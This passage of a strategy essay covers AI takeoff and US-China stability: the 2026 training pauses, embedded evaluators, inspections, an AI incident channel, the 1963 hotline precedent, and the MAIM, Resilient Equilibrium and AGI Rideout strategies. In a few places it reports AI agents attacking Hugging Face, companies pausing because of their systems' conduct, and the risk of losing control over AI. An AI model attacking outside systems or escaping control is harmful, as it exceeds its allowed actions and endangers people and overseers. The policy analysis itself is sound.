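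A pause by both countries would avoid this, but each would have to believe that the other had stopped. Shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, might give them a reason to try. In Philip Root's game models for RAND, cooperation becomes possible once he adds such dangers. The payoffs in the models are invented, but the result at least fits the events of 2026, when companies stopped some of their work because of what their own systems had done, without any agreement with competitors.

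### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause applied to models the company was preparing to release and covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

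In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set no date for this, so the length of the pause was uncertain.

The pauses with known lengths were much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted. Even if OpenAI's August pause had stopped all its research, it would have added only half a month of slack in the invented case. The actual pause covered only one kind of training, and other companies could carry on. A rival government watching the United States as a whole would have gained no time if another American company was equally close to automating its research.

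These episodes are weak evidence about how long companies could stop if they had to. The companies paused to fix particular problems and had no reason to stay paused once they thought the problems were fixed. A halt meant to give other states time would need a different condition for ending it, such as an agreement on inspections. Those states would also need proof of the halt, because a rival that doesn't know a pause has given it more time may still attack out of fear that its time is running out.

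### Evaluators and verification

Embedded evaluators could supply some of that proof. Without them, a rival government has to combine hints from buildings, publications and spies, while an evaluator inside the company can ask how much of the research is done by AI systems and whether that research is speeding up. METR's investigation inside Anthropic took 11 weeks, but a permanent team would already know the records and the staff. If it reported every month, the average delay before a change appeared in a report would be about two weeks, plus the time the team needed to understand the change. In the invented case, cutting the detection lag from 5 months to 1 would add 4 months of slack.

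The rival gains this time only if it receives the findings and believes them. An American evaluator might report only to the company or the American government, which would not shorten China's detection lag. Publishing the findings would help more, but companies may withhold sensitive parts, as Anthropic did with METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Chinese officials could also suspect an American organisation of understating its findings. Joint inspections by both countries would be more convincing, but much harder for either government to accept.

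The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for, but military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work identically. Inspectors checking one would have to see much of the other, including military and commercial secrets.

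Inspections could also make an attack easier. A rival that learns which building holds the main training run would know where to bomb, and one that has studied a company's network for verification could use that knowledge for sabotage. If inspections cut the rival's detection lag from 5 months to 2 and its response time from 4 months to 1, its slack would triple to 9 months. The extra time may reassure the rival, but the leader could reasonably see the inspections as help in planning an attack on its data centres.

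Inspections could also lead to theft. A stolen model would narrow the gap between the countries and might postpone a decisive advantage, but no leading country would admit inspectors if it expected them to enable theft. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reporting only whether research had passed an agreed level, without giving locations or methods. They would still need to see the underlying records, and the leading country would have to trust them not to pass anything on.

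Vaynman and Volpe would rather not inspect AI in general, so they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, using watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to profitable markets. This could reduce confusion about weapons, but it would do little about automated research. A company can automate research for ordinary commercial purposes, and its systems would be marked as civilian even though they might produce a decisive advantage.

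### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which agree on the substance but differ in small ways. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and gives the date as in November.

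The first session had already taken place that month, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Chinese officials involved in the talks said that time had been very short and that they would take up specific questions in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary listed what the two sides had to settle about the channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report.

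Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

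Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of that meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The AI dialogue was a separate event. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and a Caixin opinion article published three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as planned. It remains unconfirmed whether the officials met.

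A US-China AI incident channel could save time in a crisis if one government quickly and believably told the other whether an incident was deliberate. Players in RAND's cyberattack exercises needed to know this to decide how to treat China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

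Even with an instant channel, governments can't explain an incident to each other until someone understands it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began, so the American government could not have given China a full explanation any earlier. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff.

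The channel's more basic gap in a takeoff is that it covers only incidents, and a company can hand its research over to AI systems without anything going wrong. Exchanging pre-release tests would not fill this gap, since companies use their best systems internally first. The channel may prevent a war over an accident, but it will barely change the detection lag unless the two governments also agree to report automated research.

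### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

One precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev had his offer to withdraw the missiles read out on the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the link, and they opened it on 30 August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, and operators tested it every hour.

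The 1963 hotline took ten weeks to set up. By that standard, the two governments were not yet slow when EconoTimes described the unanswered questions about the AI channel, less than eight weeks after the September summit. The 1963 agreement didn't list the events that would justify a message either. It provided a link for emergencies and left its use to the leaders. A closer model for reporting incidents is a Soviet-American agreement of 1971, which came eight years after the hotline and required each side to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents.

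In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union could already see the aircraft, and the message explained their purpose. A message about AI research would be harder to trust. China might ask whether an American company had automated its research, receive a denial, and have no way to check it.

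A leader could use the channel to delay its rival. A month-long exchange of questions and reassurances would use up one of the 3 months of slack in the invented case. The rival could limit this danger by continuing to prepare while it talked, though the leader might notice the preparations and conclude that the talks were not serious.

The channel might also close when the two countries most need it. American and Chinese officers meet under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The gap of about 20 months is longer than the whole illustrative explosion in the growth models. A small technical office might survive a political quarrel better than formal meetings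 would, but Triolo thinks the AI channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. These gains would be modest and would come mostly before a crisis.

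### Rehearsing decisions other than an attack

A government can also shorten its deliberation without its rival's help. It can decide in advance who checks a technical claim, who calls the other capital, what evidence would settle the matter and which allies must have a say. Players in RAND's exercises noticed that they lacked this preparation. In 2007 Israel and the United States spent months discussing what to do about Syria's reactor, and they could have had some of that discussion beforehand.

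Nobody has measured how much time rehearsals would save in an AI crisis. Saving days or weeks seems plausible if confusion about procedure causes the delay. Rehearsals would save much less time if leaders disagreed about the evidence, and they would not shorten the years that some weapons take to develop.

Exercises that help officials decide faster can also help them attack faster. Officials who practise only military options will have only those ready. If they also practise demanding an explanation, offering inspections and protecting their own networks, they will have reversible options for the first weeks. A government could tell its rival about these exercises without revealing any targets.

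Pressure for speed could also lead commanders to rely on software. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. A person could satisfy the rule by approving a machine's recommendation in ten seconds, with hardly any deliberation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he supports the principle, but warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders might come to depend on machine recommendations in wartime.

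### Restraint, assurance and resilience

All these measures are meant to give a threatened state enough time to respond. Michael Mazarr and *AGI Rideout* instead favor reducing the need to respond. If a state can withstand its rival's new capabilities, a takeoff no longer gives it a deadline for attacking.

With the earlier numbers, the bargaining model implies that a declining state with a 50% chance of winning a war now will wait as long as its chance next year stays above about 42%. Protection might therefore be enough if it prevents a sudden collapse in the state's strength, even if some strength is lost. For a nuclear power, that probably means keeping some submarines and command links safe.

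Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. He thinks many of its benefits will take years to appear because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On that view, neither superpower is likely to face a single moment when it must attack or submit. The more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own.

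Under this strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would support the promise with transparency and joint work on shared dangers. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI programmes and accidents, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would protect its infrastructure and train its population to keep functioning through disruption. It would also disperse and defend its AI facilities and keep the means to retaliate against anyone who attacked them.

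Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. His optimism also depends heavily on a gradual transition. He writes that most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a long competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, but he accepts that a single, clear threshold could change this. His strategy is most convincing when there would be plenty of time anyway. In a takeoff lasting months, resilience would help only if the state had built it years before.

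Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on a particular forecast. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or limit its pace. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised as each superpower acquired forces that could survive a first strike. Its name refers to this ability to ride out an attack. Leaders would not have to gamble on the first warning, so they would keep more options for later.

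| Strategy | How it is meant to prevent war | What it needs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) | A state gives up its bid for dominance because it expects rivals to disrupt it | Early detection and a response that takes effect before the advantage |
| Resilient Equilibrium | States promise restraint and become confident that no rival can suddenly overpower them | Years of preparation and a fairly gradual transition |
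| AGI Rideout | Attacks achieve too little to be worth making, and the state can counter new weapons | Years of preparation, with less dependence on the speed of takeoff |

MAIM works only while data centres remain vulnerable, but the other two strategies would protect them. A state can't fully pursue both approaches, because every data centre it hardens weakens its rival's threat of sabotage. Mazarr thinks MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, and that a standing threat to strike first would bring back the danger that secure forces had reduced.

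The analogy is persuasive about retaliation, but submarines protect a state only if they stay secure against weapons that a superintelligence might design, which is the fear behind MAIM. Supporters of MAIM want to keep any state from ever developing such weapons. Frelinger and Mueller would prepare to face them, though nobody can know beforehand whether the preparations are adequate. MAIM, however, risks a war over a capability that might never have been decisive.

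Protection, though purely defensive, could also create use-it-or-lose-it pressure and so bring an attack forward. In the earlier example at λ = 1, a strike that destroyed half of a project's compute delayed it by six months. If the owner moved its chips to hardened sites and the same strike could destroy only 11%, the delay would be about three weeks. A rival that saw the construction would know that its best chance to interfere was before the work finished.

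Hardening data centres is less likely to provoke an attack if a government does it before any company is close to automating its research, when a rival has little reason to risk war over the construction. In the middle of a takeoff, the rival may take the construction as a sign that the leader expects to win. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller also suggests rewarding restraint, for example with transparency or shared technology, so that waiting looks better than attacking. A leader could offer such rewards while it was building and still exposed, but it would have to reveal enough to be believed without showing its rival where to strike.
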